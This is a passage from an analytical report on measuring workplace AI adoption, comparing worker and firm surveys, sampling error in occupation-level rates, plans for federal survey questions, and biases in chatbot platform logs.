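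Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used a list experiment with two lists to study people who take online surveys for money. They recruited 2,500 members of Prolific, an opt-in panel. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had used an AI tool to help complete a study, and gave the other 1,996 the lists, with this as the sensitive statement. The larger list group makes sense because most of the variation in people's counts comes from the harmless statements, which makes list experiments imprecise.

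None of the five worker surveys uses this method, so the size of any such bias in their rates is unknown. Repeating the experiment with "I used AI at work last week" as the sensitive statement would measure it.

### Online answers and low response

Differences in mode, or how people give their answers, probably explain little of the spread among the American rates. Gallup, the Federal Reserve and the Real-Time Population Survey collect answers online, the Census Bureau collects almost all of its answers online, and Pew adds a few telephone interviews to its online survey. Answering online could still raise all five rates. This may be one reason why the European Central Bank's online survey found twice as much AI use in 2024 as Eurofound's in-person survey.

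Recruiting at random doesn't remove the problem, because most people decline. Pew publishes the response rate at each stage of its February survey. Of the people it first contacted, 12 percent answered a recruitment survey, and 74 percent of those it then invited joined the panel. By February, 40 percent of those who joined were still active, and 87 percent of the active members in the sample answered. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3 percent.

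Frequent internet users may be more willing to join survey panels and may also use more AI, which would inflate estimates of AI use. Pew tries to correct for this by weighting its sample on how often people use the internet, among many other traits, which should remove some of the excess. Gallup lists only sex, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region as weighting variables, so its weights won't correct for it.

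### Counting firms or counting their workers

Adoption rates vary far more across surveys of firms than across surveys of workers. *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) found rates from 5 to about 40 percent among firms and from 20 to 40 percent among workers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent estimates differ more than tenfold.

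At the end of 2025, about 18 percent of US firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, while the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives found that 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that used it. The first figure counts every firm equally, while the second weights each firm by its number of employees.

| Firm | Employees | Has the firm adopted AI? | Employees who use AI |
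|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping office | 10 | No | 0 |
| Accounting partnership | 40 | No | 0 |
| Bank | 950 | Yes | 380 |

Of three firms with 1,000 employees in total, only the bank has adopted AI, so the adoption rate for firms is 33 percent. The bank employs 950 of the 1,000, so the rate weighted by workers is 95 percent. Only 380 employees, or 38 percent, use AI. If the bookkeeping office had adopted AI instead of the bank, the rate for firms would still be 33 percent, but the rate weighted by workers would be 1 percent.

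The American economy is almost as lopsided as this example. According to Allen, 95 percent of firms have fewer than 50 employees, and together they employ 27 percent of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9 percent of firms and employ 56 percent of workers. If every firm with 50 or more employees used AI and 17 percent of the smaller ones did, only 21 percent of firms would have adopted AI, but they would employ 78 percent of workers. The two published rates are therefore almost compatible.

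But it is hard to believe that every firm with 50 employees uses AI, so other differences must matter too. The Atlanta Fed showed executives a list of seven technologies, while the Census Bureau asked one general question. The Atlanta Fed also heard from only 1,032 executives, just 38 percent of them at firms with fewer than 50 employees. Its rate is 69 percent even when it counts each of those firms once.

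Some commercial surveys also rely heavily on large companies. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* describes a comparison between a Census Bureau rate of about 9 percent and a 72 percent rate from the consulting firm McKinsey, whose sample had too many large corporations. But Brookings also cites a 2025 US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 58 percent of small businesses said they used generative AI. Firm size can't explain that figure, but how the firms were chosen and how the question was worded probably do.

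Worker and firm surveys agree better on which industries use AI most. Allen gives rates for both at the end of 2025.

| Industry | Workers who use generative AI | Firms that use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 70% | 37% |
| Finance | 63% | 30% |
| Professional services | 62% | 33% |
| Real estate | 58% | 24% |
| Wholesale trade | 48% | 13% |
| Accommodation and food | 21% | 8% |

The two columns rank the sectors in the same order, except that finance and professional services swap places. Readers can use either column to see whether wholesalers lag behind banks, but the adoption rates in one column are not a substitute for those in the other.

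### What the new wording changed

The Census Bureau sends the Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 1.2 million businesses, one group at a time. From September 2023, the survey asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag's figures show that the measured rate jumped when the bureau changed this wording to "any of its business functions" in November 2025.

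The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms: How You Ask Matters* (2026) explains why surveys report different adoption rates. Eurostat shows European firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. Of the firms that use AI, 21 percent use it in production, while more use it for marketing and sales (35 percent), organizing the business (31 percent) or accounting (23 percent). So about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production.

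The economists then applied the European pattern to the United States. In early 2025 about 7 percent of American firms used AI in production, which would imply that 34 percent used it for any purpose. By October the production rate was 10 percent, which would imply 45 percent for any purpose. The new question gave 17 percent, so the new wording closed only part of the gap the economists had expected it to close.

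Eurostat reports higher adoption rates than the US Census Bureau. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but leaving them out of the American data makes little difference. The list of technologies in Eurostat's survey seems a likelier cause, since the Census Bureau also found higher rates when it ran supplements with longer lists.

Alternatively, many American firms may have already understood the old question broadly. An accounting firm that used a chatbot to draft a client's report was using it to produce a service, so it would already have said yes. Allen's figures by industry fit this explanation. In professional services, the new wording raised the rate by less than half, from about 23 to 33 percent. In manufacturing, where marketing and bookkeeping are clearly separate from making goods, it more than doubled the rate, from about 5 to 12 percent.

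The new series has changed little since then. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* (2026) reports adoption rates between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026.

### Who answers for the firm

The person who fills in a firm's questionnaire may not know whether the staff use AI. In the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, 10 to 11 percent of respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used it. Even if all of those firms did, the rate would rise by at most 11 points, so these responses can't explain much of the gap between 18 and 78 percent.

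Executives report much higher AI adoption in their organizations than employees do. In the last quarter of 2025, judging from Kemp's figures, 38 percent of employees told Gallup that their organization had integrated AI, and about one in five didn't know. Counting everyone who didn't know as a yes would bring the share to 58 percent, still 20 points below the share implied by executives' answers. Gallup's wording is stricter, since a firm can use AI somewhere without having "integrated" it. Employees may also be unaware of a machine-learning system in another department.

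Gallup's web page confuses a share of employees with a share of organizations. It reports that 49 percent of employees said in August 2026 that their organization had integrated AI, then describes this as 49 percent of US organizations. The share of organizations is almost certainly lower, because large firms employ most workers and adopt AI more often.

A firm can also count as an AI user even if it uses AI very little. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69 percent of the firms used AI and that more than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week. But the executives averaged only an hour and a half of use a week, and about nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

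Workers can open a free chatbot on their own, even if their firm has not adopted AI. In August 2026, 53 percent of employees told Gallup that they used AI in their role, while 49 percent said their organization had integrated it. Allen treats the share of workers at firms that have adopted AI as an upper bound on how many have access to it at work, which is reasonable for tools the employer provides but can miss workers who find their own.

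## How many respondents an occupation-level rate needs

Most surveys are too small to measure what share of workers in a single occupation use AI. In the four combined waves of the Real-Time Population Survey, the average detailed occupation has 28 respondents. If 14 of them use AI, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31 to 69 percent.

### The margin of error

Suppose a researcher picks 28 accountants at random and 14 of them use AI. Another 28 might include 11 users, or 17. The standard error measures how much the rate typically varies from one such sample to the next:

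standard error = √(d × p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share who use AI, n is the number of respondents and d is the design effect. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual margin of error. If the researcher repeated the survey many times, the true rate would fall within that margin of the measured rate about 95 percent of the time. The margin is widest when the rate is 50 percent.

The design effect, d, compares the survey's precision with that of a simple random sample of the same size, for which d is 1. Unequal weights raise d. If half the respondents have a weight of 1.5 and half have a weight of 0.5, the average squared weight is (2.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 1.25 and the average weight is 1. Dividing the average squared weight by the square of the average weight gives a d of 1.25, so 100 such respondents give the same precision as 80 from a simple random sample. Interviewing neighbors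 also raises d, because neighbors tend to have similar jobs and incomes.

The table assumes about 500 detailed occupations of equal size and an adoption rate of 50 percent. A design effect of 1.5 is only an illustration.

| Sample | Workers | Per occupation | Margin if d = 1 | Margin if d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-Time Population Survey, one wave | 3,480 | 7 | ±37 points | ±45 points |
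| Real-Time Population Survey, four waves | 13,920 | 28 | ±19 | ±23 |
| Gallup, February 2026 | 23,717 | 47 | ±14 | ±18 |
| Current Population Survey, one month | 39,600 | 79 | ±11 | ±14 |
| Sample needed for a 5-point margin | 192,500 | 385 | ±5 | ±6 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents. A 5-point margin requires about 385 respondents. A survey would need about 190,000 workers to include that many from an occupation with 0.2 percent of all workers.

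Real occupations vary a lot in size. If accountants make up 1 percent of workers, the four waves contain about 139 of them, which gives a margin of 8 points. An occupation must include about 0.14 percent of workers to reach 20 respondents, the minimum Bick and colleagues set for reporting a rate. At that minimum, the margin on a rate of 50 percent is 22 points, even with d = 1.

Comparing two occupations requires more people, because both rates are uncertain. With 28 respondents in each, the margin of error on the difference is 26 percentage points. Rates for a task within an occupation are also less precise. If only 13 of 28 accountants prepare tax returns, the rate of AI use for that task has a margin of error of 27 points.

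The margin-of-error formula fails for rates near zero. If none of 20 respondents uses AI, it gives a margin of zero, but even if the true rate were 14 percent, about 5 percent of such samples would contain no users. Bick and colleagues list ten tasks with a measured rate of exactly zero, including maintaining medical equipment. If only 20 respondents perform one of those tasks, the zero rules out widespread AI use but not a rate of 10 percent.

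The margin of error also covers only chance variation. If an opt-in panel attracts accountants who like chatbots, recruiting more of them won't make the rate more accurate.

### What noise does to a list of occupations

Suppose 200 occupations all have a true adoption rate of 40 percent, and a survey reaches 20 workers in each. By chance, about four occupations will show rates of 65 percent or more, and about three will show 15 percent or less. Readers could easily mistake these for real differences between occupations.

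Sampling noise exaggerates the real differences between occupations' adoption rates. The variance of the measured rates is roughly the variance of the true rates plus the sampling variance. Suppose the true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, close to the 21 points implied by Bick and colleagues' published distribution. With 28 respondents per occupation, the measured rates would have a standard deviation of 22 points. With the seven from a single wave, the standard deviation would be 27 points, and many more occupations would appear to have very high or very low adoption.

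Small occupations tend to appear at both ends of a ranking because their rates vary most by chance. The ten highest rates in Bick and colleagues' ranking range from 78 percent for computer and information systems managers to 87 percent for computer and information research scientists. With 20 respondents, a rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the order within the top ten means little for any occupation near the minimum sample size. The general pattern is more believable, since chance is unlikely to explain why six of the ten are computing occupations.

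Noise in these rates also weakens their correlations with other measures, such as exposure scores. A score that correlated at 0.80 with the true rates would correlate at only about 0.73 with rates based on 28 respondents per occupation. The share of variation it explained would fall from 64 to 53 percent from noise alone.

### How stable the rates are between waves

Bick and colleagues compared the rates from November 2025 with those from each of the other three waves and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for occupations and 0.73 to 0.76 for tasks. This is strong evidence that the survey picks up real differences, because rates that were mostly noise would correlate only weakly between waves.

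It also suggests that noise isn't the main reason exposure scores explain only about half of the variation between occupations. If single waves have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, about 94 percent of the variation in a four-wave average should be signal. Correcting for the remaining noise would raise the share of variation that the best score explains from 53 to about 56 percent.

But this comparison is much more reassuring about common occupations, such as accountants, than about rare ones. It includes only occupations with at least ten respondents in every wave, so at least 40 in total, and gives larger ones more weight. An occupation with 25 respondents is large enough for a published rate but too small to be included. If true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points across occupations, I'd expect a correlation of about 0.8 for occupations with 24 respondents per wave, but only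 0.45 for those with five.

A high correlation doesn't rule out errors that recur in every wave. If the coding program keeps putting the same kind of office worker in a construction occupation, that occupation's rate will be wrong each time.

### Do 61 percent of construction equipment operators use AI?

In Bick and colleagues' data, the rate for construction equipment operators is 60.7 percent, against 19.5 percent predicted from exposure. No other occupation exceeds its prediction by as much. Their table doesn't give the number of respondents for the occupation, but the minimum is 20 and an occupation of average size would have 28, so the margin of error is probably around 20 points.

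Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the true rate were 19.5 percent, fewer than one in 10,000 random samples of 20 would contain 12 or more users. Even a search through a few hundred occupations would be unlikely to turn up such a sample. But if the true rate were 40 percent, about one sample in 18 would contain that many users, and several hundred occupations could easily include a few such cases.

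Mistakes in coding occupations could add to the error. Suppose a sample of 20 contains 16 equipment operators, eight of whom use AI, and four office workers miscoded as operators, all of whom use it. The measured rate would be 60 percent instead of 50. My best guess is that equipment operators use AI more than their exposure score suggests, but that fewer than 61 percent of them use it.

Several other occupations with unexpectedly high rates are probably small too, including computer and office machine repairers (76 percent, against an expected 36), industrial electrical and electronics repairers (73 against 34), and shuttle drivers and chauffeurs (56 against 30). The unexpectedly low rates are easier to trust. Customer service representatives are one of the largest office occupations, so noise is very unlikely to explain why their rate is 30 percent rather than the expected 61.

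### Getting more precise rates

Combining survey waves is the cheapest remedy. Using four waves halves the margin of error for an average occupation, from 37 to 19 percentage points. But adoption rises between waves, so the combined rate may be about four points too low for May 2026. For an occupation with seven respondents per wave, the gain in precision outweighs this error. For one of the 22 major groups, with about 158 workers per wave, the two roughly cancel out.

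Researchers can also combine occupations into major groups. With all four waves, the average major group has 633 respondents and a margin of 4 points. But rates vary widely within these groups. Office and administrative support includes both receptionists, at 8 percent, and insurance claims clerks, at 34 percent. Construction and extraction includes painters and paperhangers, at 10 percent, along with the equipment operators. Some major groups were also too small for weighting the survey, so Bick and colleagues had to merge three pairs of them, such as legal occupations with community and social service occupations.

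The 98 minor groups in the US occupational classification are a compromise between detail and precision. They would average 142 respondents each over four waves, giving a margin of error of 8 percentage points.

Shrinkage keeps the detailed occupations but pulls each measured rate toward the rate expected from similar occupations. It pulls hardest where there are few respondents:

adjusted rate = w × measured rate + (1 − w) × expected rate

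w = V / (V + S²)

S is the standard error of the measured rate, and V is the variance of true rates around their expected values. If true rates have a variance of 400 squared percentage points and exposure scores explain half of it, V is 200. For equipment operators, with 28 respondents, S² is about 85, so w, the weight on the measured rate, is 0.70. The measured rate is 60.7 percent and the expected rate is 19.5 percent, so the adjusted rate is 0.70 × 60.7 + 0.30 × 19.5, or about 48 percent. With 300 respondents, the adjusted rate would be 59 percent, because the measured rate would be more precise and get more weight.

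Shrinkage assumes that similar occupations use AI at similar rates. If equipment operators really do use AI at an unusual rate, the method hides part of that difference. Researchers also can't use rates adjusted with exposure scores to test those scores, because the adjustment has already moved the rates toward what the scores predict.

Oversampling means recruiting extra people from chosen occupations. Surveying 385 accountants would cost about $2,100 at the $5.50 Qualtrics charges per questionnaire, and surveying 385 workers in each of 500 occupations would cost about $1.1 million. These estimates hold only if Qualtrics can find the workers. If it doesn't know panel members' occupations in advance, it has to screen about 500 workers to find one in an occupation with 0.2 percent of employment. Oversampled workers also need smaller weights in national estimates, which raises the design effect.

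### Why some cells are blank

Researchers leave out cells with few respondents because the rates are too imprecise. Statistical agencies also leave them out to protect confidentiality. If a table covered only three actuaries in a county and showed that all three used AI, anyone who knew one of them would learn how that person had answered.

When an agency withholds one figure, it often has to withhold another. Suppose it withholds the figure for actuaries but reports that 40 of 100 finance workers use AI, and that 38 of the 97 who aren't actuaries do. Readers can subtract to find that two of the three actuaries use it, so the agency has to withhold one of the reported figures as well.

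Such gaps are common even in large surveys. Goldschlag found that confidentiality rules removed about 28 percent of the Business Trends and Outlook Survey's state-level figures on firms' AI use from 2023 to 2025. Splitting the data by occupation would create many more small cells.

Blank cells can also bias an average of the remaining rates. If an agency hid every cell with fewer than ten AI users, it would remove mostly small occupations and those with little AI use, so the average of the published rates would be too high.

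### Why the Current Population Survey doesn't ask about AI

As of June 2026, the Current Population Survey (CPS) had no questions about AI, Goldschlag reports. The survey seems well suited to measuring AI use by occupation, since it reaches about 39,600 employed people aged 18 to 64 a month. A CPS supplement also asked about computer use between 1984 and 2003, and Bick and colleagues modeled their questions on it.

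One reason is that the agencies want shorter interviews. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, sponsors a Current Population Survey supplement on internet use. When it invited comments on the November 2025 version, four of the 14 responses asked for questions about AI. NTIA's *A-2 Comment Summaries and Responses* (2025) says the agency added no questions at all, because response rates were falling and the Census Bureau wanted to reduce interview times. NTIA's draft questionnaire (2025) asks about talking to digital assistants such as Alexa and Siri, but not about generative AI at work.

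The survey's response rate, in percent, fell from the low 90s to the upper 60s over 15 years, according to *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The sample of 60,000 eligible households is the same size as in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61 percent. A net change of fewer than 50 answers could now move the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point.

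The agencies are therefore concentrating on letting people answer online. To check whether this changes the results, they want to run a second survey of 45,000 households a month for about 18 months, as part of a plan costing about $60 million a year. The report mentions AI only as an opportunity for a later redesign.

According to The Census Project's *FRN for the Current Population Survey 2026 Field Test* (2026), a smaller test of online answers was due to run from July to October 2026, and changes to the survey were due to be phased in during 2027 and 2028. The agencies also scheduled a public webinar for November 10. The announcement, as reported in Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), covers costs and response rates but doesn't mention AI.

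### Proposals for new questions

In a March 2026 letter, senators named the CPS among several surveys with room for AI questions (Government Executive, 2026). They asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to consider CPS supplements on AI and "task specific questions" (U.S. Senate, 2026). In June, Goldschlag recommended asking CPS respondents whether they use generative AI at work and at home, for which tasks, and how intensively.

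The most detailed proposal is *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. It proposes three monthly CPS questions about whether people used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provides it. Researchers could then compare AI use with the same people's employment, hours and earnings.

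The foundation also drafted a longer annual supplement, with questions about time saved, reasons for not using AI, and a list of tasks. The task list is the same for every occupation, so it would miss the same specialized uses as the Census Bureau's list. The supplement's main adoption question has no reference period, while the monthly question covers the past month, so the two would probably produce different rates.

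### What one month of the CPS could measure

With a simple random sample of 39,600 workers, a national rate of 50 percent would have a margin of error of half a percentage point. The 22 major occupation groups would average 1,800 workers each, with a margin of about 2 points. Occupations with at least 1 percent of workers, such as accountants in the example above, would have margins of 5 points or less. An average detailed occupation would have a margin of 11 points. The survey's real design effect would widen all of these margins.

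A supplement could also yield fewer answers than the main survey. For questions about online activities, the NTIA supplement picks one internet user per household at random, so a working couple would provide one answer instead of two. Its wording lets one household member answer for another. That works well enough for asking whether someone has a job, but an auditor's husband may not know that she uses a chatbot to edit her reports.

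Each additional month of CPS data adds relatively few new workers, because most households in one month's sample are also in the next. The CPS asks some earnings questions only in a household's fourth and eighth interviews, which are a year apart. Asking about AI on the same schedule would reach about 119,000 different workers in a year. An average occupation would have 238 respondents and a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, though the estimate would average over a year in which adoption was rising.

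The planned test of online answers could eventually help too, because the agencies want to add its households to the main sample when it ends. If all of them stayed and responded at the same rate, the monthly margin for an average occupation would fall from 11 to between 8 and 9 points.

### The plan for the American Time Use Survey

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) has chosen the American Time Use Survey for its first AI questions and took comments on the plan until September 8. The questions are scheduled to run for two years from January 2027, according to the July notice quoted in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026). They would cover whether people use AI, for which tasks, and how use varies across occupational groups. In July, the bureau was still seeking clearance from the White House budget office, according to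 FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026).

The Foundation for American Innovation wants AI questions in a new long-term study of young people due to start in 2027. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics has proposed suspending that study in its 2027 budget request to save $14.5 million.

The time-use survey could link AI use to a full day's activities, but its sample is much smaller than the CPS's. It has recently interviewed roughly 8,000 people a year. If six in ten have jobs, two years would provide about 9,600 workers. The 22 major groups would average about 436 workers each, for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Detailed occupations would average 19 workers each, just below Bick and colleagues' minimum for reporting a rate.

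## Platform logs: detailed tasks, selected users

AI companies can classify millions of conversations with their products, so small samples are less of a problem than in surveys. But their logs leave out everyone who doesn't use the product, and most logs don't record the user's job, so researchers have to guess it from what people type.

### From conversations to occupations

Suppose a company draws 100,000 conversations at random. A classifier, usually an AI model, matches each one to an O*NET task. Yin and Ogut explain that Anthropic's system, Clio, represents conversations and task descriptions as points in the same mathematical space and picks the task nearest to each conversation. If 1,000 conversations match the 29 tasks listed for accountants and auditors, that occupation's share is 1 percent.

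The 1 percent is the share of conversations that resemble accountants' work, so none of those 1,000 users has to be an accountant. A café owner who asks a chatbot how to record depreciation adds to that share, and so does a student with bookkeeping homework. When an accountant asks for help with a spreadsheet macro, the conversation probably counts toward software developers.

Companies can filter out some of this. For its January report, Anthropic (2026) had its chatbot, Claude, label conversations from November 2025 as personal, educational or work. Keeping only the work conversations would remove the student but not the café owner, who is working.

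### What the companies release

Anthropic began its Economic Index with a 2025 study of millions of Claude conversations. The index's public data page, last updated on June 26, 2026, covers every US state and hundreds of occupations. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) raised its sampling rate enough to show hourly usage and began labeling what each conversation produced. It gives separate monthly results for conversations and for its application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude.

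OpenAI publishes data on ordinary ChatGPT use under the name Signals. Bick and colleagues compare the February 2026 release with their survey across O*NET's 332 intermediate activities. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, August 2026) describes a different group, the users of ChatGPT Enterprise, which employers buy and administer. The researchers, who are OpenAI staff and paid contractors, linked 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organizations to users' job titles. They classified 8.7 million of these messages, from 973 organizations, by task.

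Microsoft's main public dataset is still the 200,000 Bing Copilot conversations that Tomlinson and colleagues classified. A later study by Microsoft researchers (2026) covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software. Chatterji and colleagues report that it shows how tasks differ between occupations and industries. *Google's AI Economy ATLAS v1.0* (2026) maps the use of Google's Gemini products, but Google hasn't released the figures for individual tasks, so outsiders can't compare them with those from other platforms.

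### Who is on the platform

Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's share of chats by its share of US employment to measure how much a platform's users differ from the workforce. A ratio of 1 means the two shares match. The table uses their figures for February 2026.

| Occupation group | Share of employment | Share of consumer Claude chats | Ratio | Share of Claude API use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 9.5 | 51.7% |
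| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 7.4 | 5.2% |
| Education and library | 5.8% | 13.5% | 2.3 | 3.1% |
| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 17.6% |
| Business and financial | 6.7% | 4.8% | 0.7 | 3.5% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.08 | 0.1% |
| Transportation and material moving | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.2% |

The gaps are larger than Yin and Ogut say. They write that the ratios span a factor of 72, but computing's ratio is about 119 times that of food preparation and about 420 times that of transportation. The 72 matches 9.41 divided by 0.13, two values from an appendix table, but the lowest value in that column is 0.06. They also list business and financial occupations, the group that includes accountants, as overrepresented, but on Claude that group's share of chats is below its share of employment.

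A high ratio of chats per worker does not necessarily indicate bias, because a larger share of computing workers may use AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey in late 2024, 55 percent of computing workers and 10 percent of food preparation workers said they used AI for their jobs, a nearly sixfold difference. That leaves a factor of about 20 to explain. Computing workers may chat more often or prefer Claude, and the classifier may assign other people's chats to them.

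Workers use different AI platforms, so the choice of platform affects which workers a log covers. Among the workers in those late-2024 surveys who used AI, 73 percent used ChatGPT, 46 percent used Gemini and 12 percent used Claude (respondents could name more than one). Claude's share may have changed a lot since then, but a log of Claude conversations can't represent people who use only ChatGPT.

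Estimates of web traffic can be used to compare competing chatbots, which no company can do with its own log. But a visit could involve one message or fifty, and traffic figures miss most use through phone apps and other software. They also don't show whether the visitor was working or in what occupation.

A platform's mix of users can also change within months. Between December 2024 and February 2026, 42 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking by share of Claude conversations. Anthropic launched Claude Code, its programming tool, during that period. Yin and Ogut write that computing's overall share rose from 28 to 32 percent, but a table in their appendix shows it falling from 37 to 32 percent, so the direction of the change is unclear.

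### Reweighting to match the workforce

Yin and Ogut try to remove the effect of a platform's unusual user base. They treat a score built from chats as

platform score = ratio × true exposure + task selection + noise

Task selection arises when an occupation's users bring an unusual mix of tasks to the platform. For example, accountants who use Claude may write more spreadsheet code than other accountants. No representative dataset records how long workers spend on each O*NET task, so Yin and Ogut can't measure task selection. They divide the score by the ratio, which they can calculate.

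For computing occupations as a group, that means dividing by 9.5. For food preparation, it means dividing by 0.08, or multiplying by about 12.6, which magnifies any noise in the few chats that resemble kitchen work. Reweighting also removes real differences in how much workers use AI. That may suit a study of what AI could do in each job, but not a study of what workers do with it.

Yin and Ogut's main test uses a score that Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic published in 2026. The score combines shares of Claude conversations with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of what AI can do. Yin and Ogut apply it to 13.1 million records from the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey, for 2015 to 2024. They compare how employment changed after 2022 in occupations with high and low scores. Before reweighting, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with employment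 0.139 percentage points lower. After reweighting, the difference was 0.010 points, or 93 percent smaller.

For a score built from Microsoft's Copilot data, the coefficient shrank by 42 percent, from 0.191 to 0.110 points. Yin and Ogut attribute the smaller reduction to Copilot's users resembling the workforce more closely. But they describe the score as a rating, from 0 to 1, of how applicable AI is to each occupation. Such a rating could resemble employment shares even if it is a poor measure of who uses Copilot.

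They also test the Massenkoff and McCrory score against the government's job growth projections for 2024 to 2034. Before reweighting, a score one standard deviation higher went with projected growth over the decade that was 0.70 points lower. Reweighting reduced that difference by 45 percent, to 0.38 points.

These reductions may not come only from correcting for unrepresentative users, because reweighting may also build the size of an occupation into its score in place of its exposure to AI. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that if a score is only a share of chats, dividing it by the ratio leaves the occupation's share of employment. With the combined score, the top of the ranking moves from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. These last three are all large occupations, but having more workers doesn't make an occupation's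 work more exposed to AI.

The same problem affects their illustration of how a $10 billion retraining fund might be spent. Dividing the money by shares of Claude conversations would send 39 percent to occupations with high wages and many graduates. Using employment shares instead would spread it more evenly but would not take AI into account.

### The assumption behind the bounds

Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted coefficients as bounds on the true one. For projected job growth, the range is a decline of 0.38 to 0.70 points. They assume that task selection pushes the coefficient in the same direction as having too many users from certain occupations, which they say current data can't verify.

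But that assumption seems to put the true value outside the range. Suppose the true decline is 0.30 points, and the mix of occupations adds 0.32 and task selection adds 0.08, giving an original estimate of 0.70. Reweighting removes the 0.32 and leaves 0.38, which is still too high because it includes the task-selection bias. For the true value to lie between the two estimates, the two biases would have to work in opposite directions, or reweighting would have to change the task-selection bias as well.

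### Do consumer and enterprise data give opposite results?

Yin and Ogut compare data from two Anthropic products, consumer Claude and the API (which they call the enterprise channel), and report employment effects with opposite signs. The table gives the change in employment, in percentage points, for a score one standard deviation higher.

| Score | Consumer, Aug 2025 | API, Aug 2025 | Consumer, Feb 2026 | API, Feb 2026 |
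|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of conversations only | −0.163 | −0.144 | −0.222 | −0.152 |
| Combined with capability ratings | −0.087 | +0.015 | −0.076 | +0.055 |
| Combined, without 2020 and 2021 | +0.006 | −0.042 | +0.069 | +0.025 |

These results are weak support for a reversal. The signs differ only for the combined score, and neither positive API coefficient in the second row is statistically distinguishable from zero. When Yin and Ogut leave out the pandemic years of 2020 and 2021, both consumer coefficients turn positive and the API coefficient for August 2025 turns negative.

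They attribute the difference to which workers reach Claude through each channel, because the model and the classifier are the same. But the February 2026 consumer estimate uses 5.8 million survey records and the API estimate 4.5 million, so the two estimates don't cover the same workers. Many API requests also come from automated programs rather than from workers typing.

The largest of the ten employment coefficients is about 22 times the smallest. The claimed factor of 1.9 holds for the eight that Yin and Ogut didn't reweight, which range from −0.116 to −0.222.

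Dropping the pandemic years also eliminates the 93 percent reduction. Without them, the combined score's coefficient is −0.003 before reweighting and −0.020 afterwards, and neither differs significantly from zero. The reduction for Copilot grows to 78 percent.

The comparison over time has another weakness. To interpret the coefficients as effects of AI, Yin and Ogut would have to show that employment in high-score and low-score occupations was moving in parallel before ChatGPT. They report three different results for this check. None of seven measures fails it in the main text, six of ten fail in the robustness section, and six of seven fail in two appendix tables, where only the reweighted combined score passes.

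If the tables are right, the coefficients may partly reflect trends that began before ChatGPT. Yin and Ogut reply that they don't need parallel trends to show that results differ across platforms. That is a fair defense of their central point, but it doesn't make the coefficients good estimates of how AI affects employment.

The projections test supports the central point without relying on trends over time. A Copilot score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.50 points less projected job growth, while a higher rate of AI use in the Real-Time Population Survey was associated with 1.67 points more. The survey figure is rough because it covers only 270 occupations, some with as few as five respondents. Still, a researcher who used only one source could get the direction of the relationship wrong.

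### How chats become tasks

Even if a platform's users perfectly matched the workforce, its occupation figures could still be misleading, because the classifier might assign chats to the wrong tasks. Such errors can move use from one occupation to another, as when the classifier assigns an accountant's chat to editors. Yin and Ogut's ratio therefore mixes misclassification with differences in who uses the platform, although they describe misclassification as a separate problem within occupations.

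Bick and colleagues compared three companies' logs with their own survey, in which workers choose from ten activities for their occupation. They converted the survey answers into shares of AI use by counting each worker once for every task they use AI for, so a worker who uses AI for two of her six tasks adds two to the total.

| | Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest task | 4.1% | 15.1% | 16.7% | 23.2% |
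| Share of the ten largest tasks | 22.2% | 53.0% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Correlation with the survey | – | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Rank correlation with the survey | – | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Correlation with the survey, 37 broader activities | – | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.21 |

The logs don't match each other well either. The correlation is 0.38 between OpenAI's and Anthropic's logs, 0.26 between OpenAI's and Microsoft's, and 0.08 between Anthropic's and Microsoft's.

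In the OpenAI data, the largest task is "Edit written materials or documents", with 15.1 percent of messages. Only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists this task. (Yin and Ogut quote 1.6 percent from an earlier version of the comparison.) Many more people edit documents at work, but for most occupations O*NET includes editing in a larger task, such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents.

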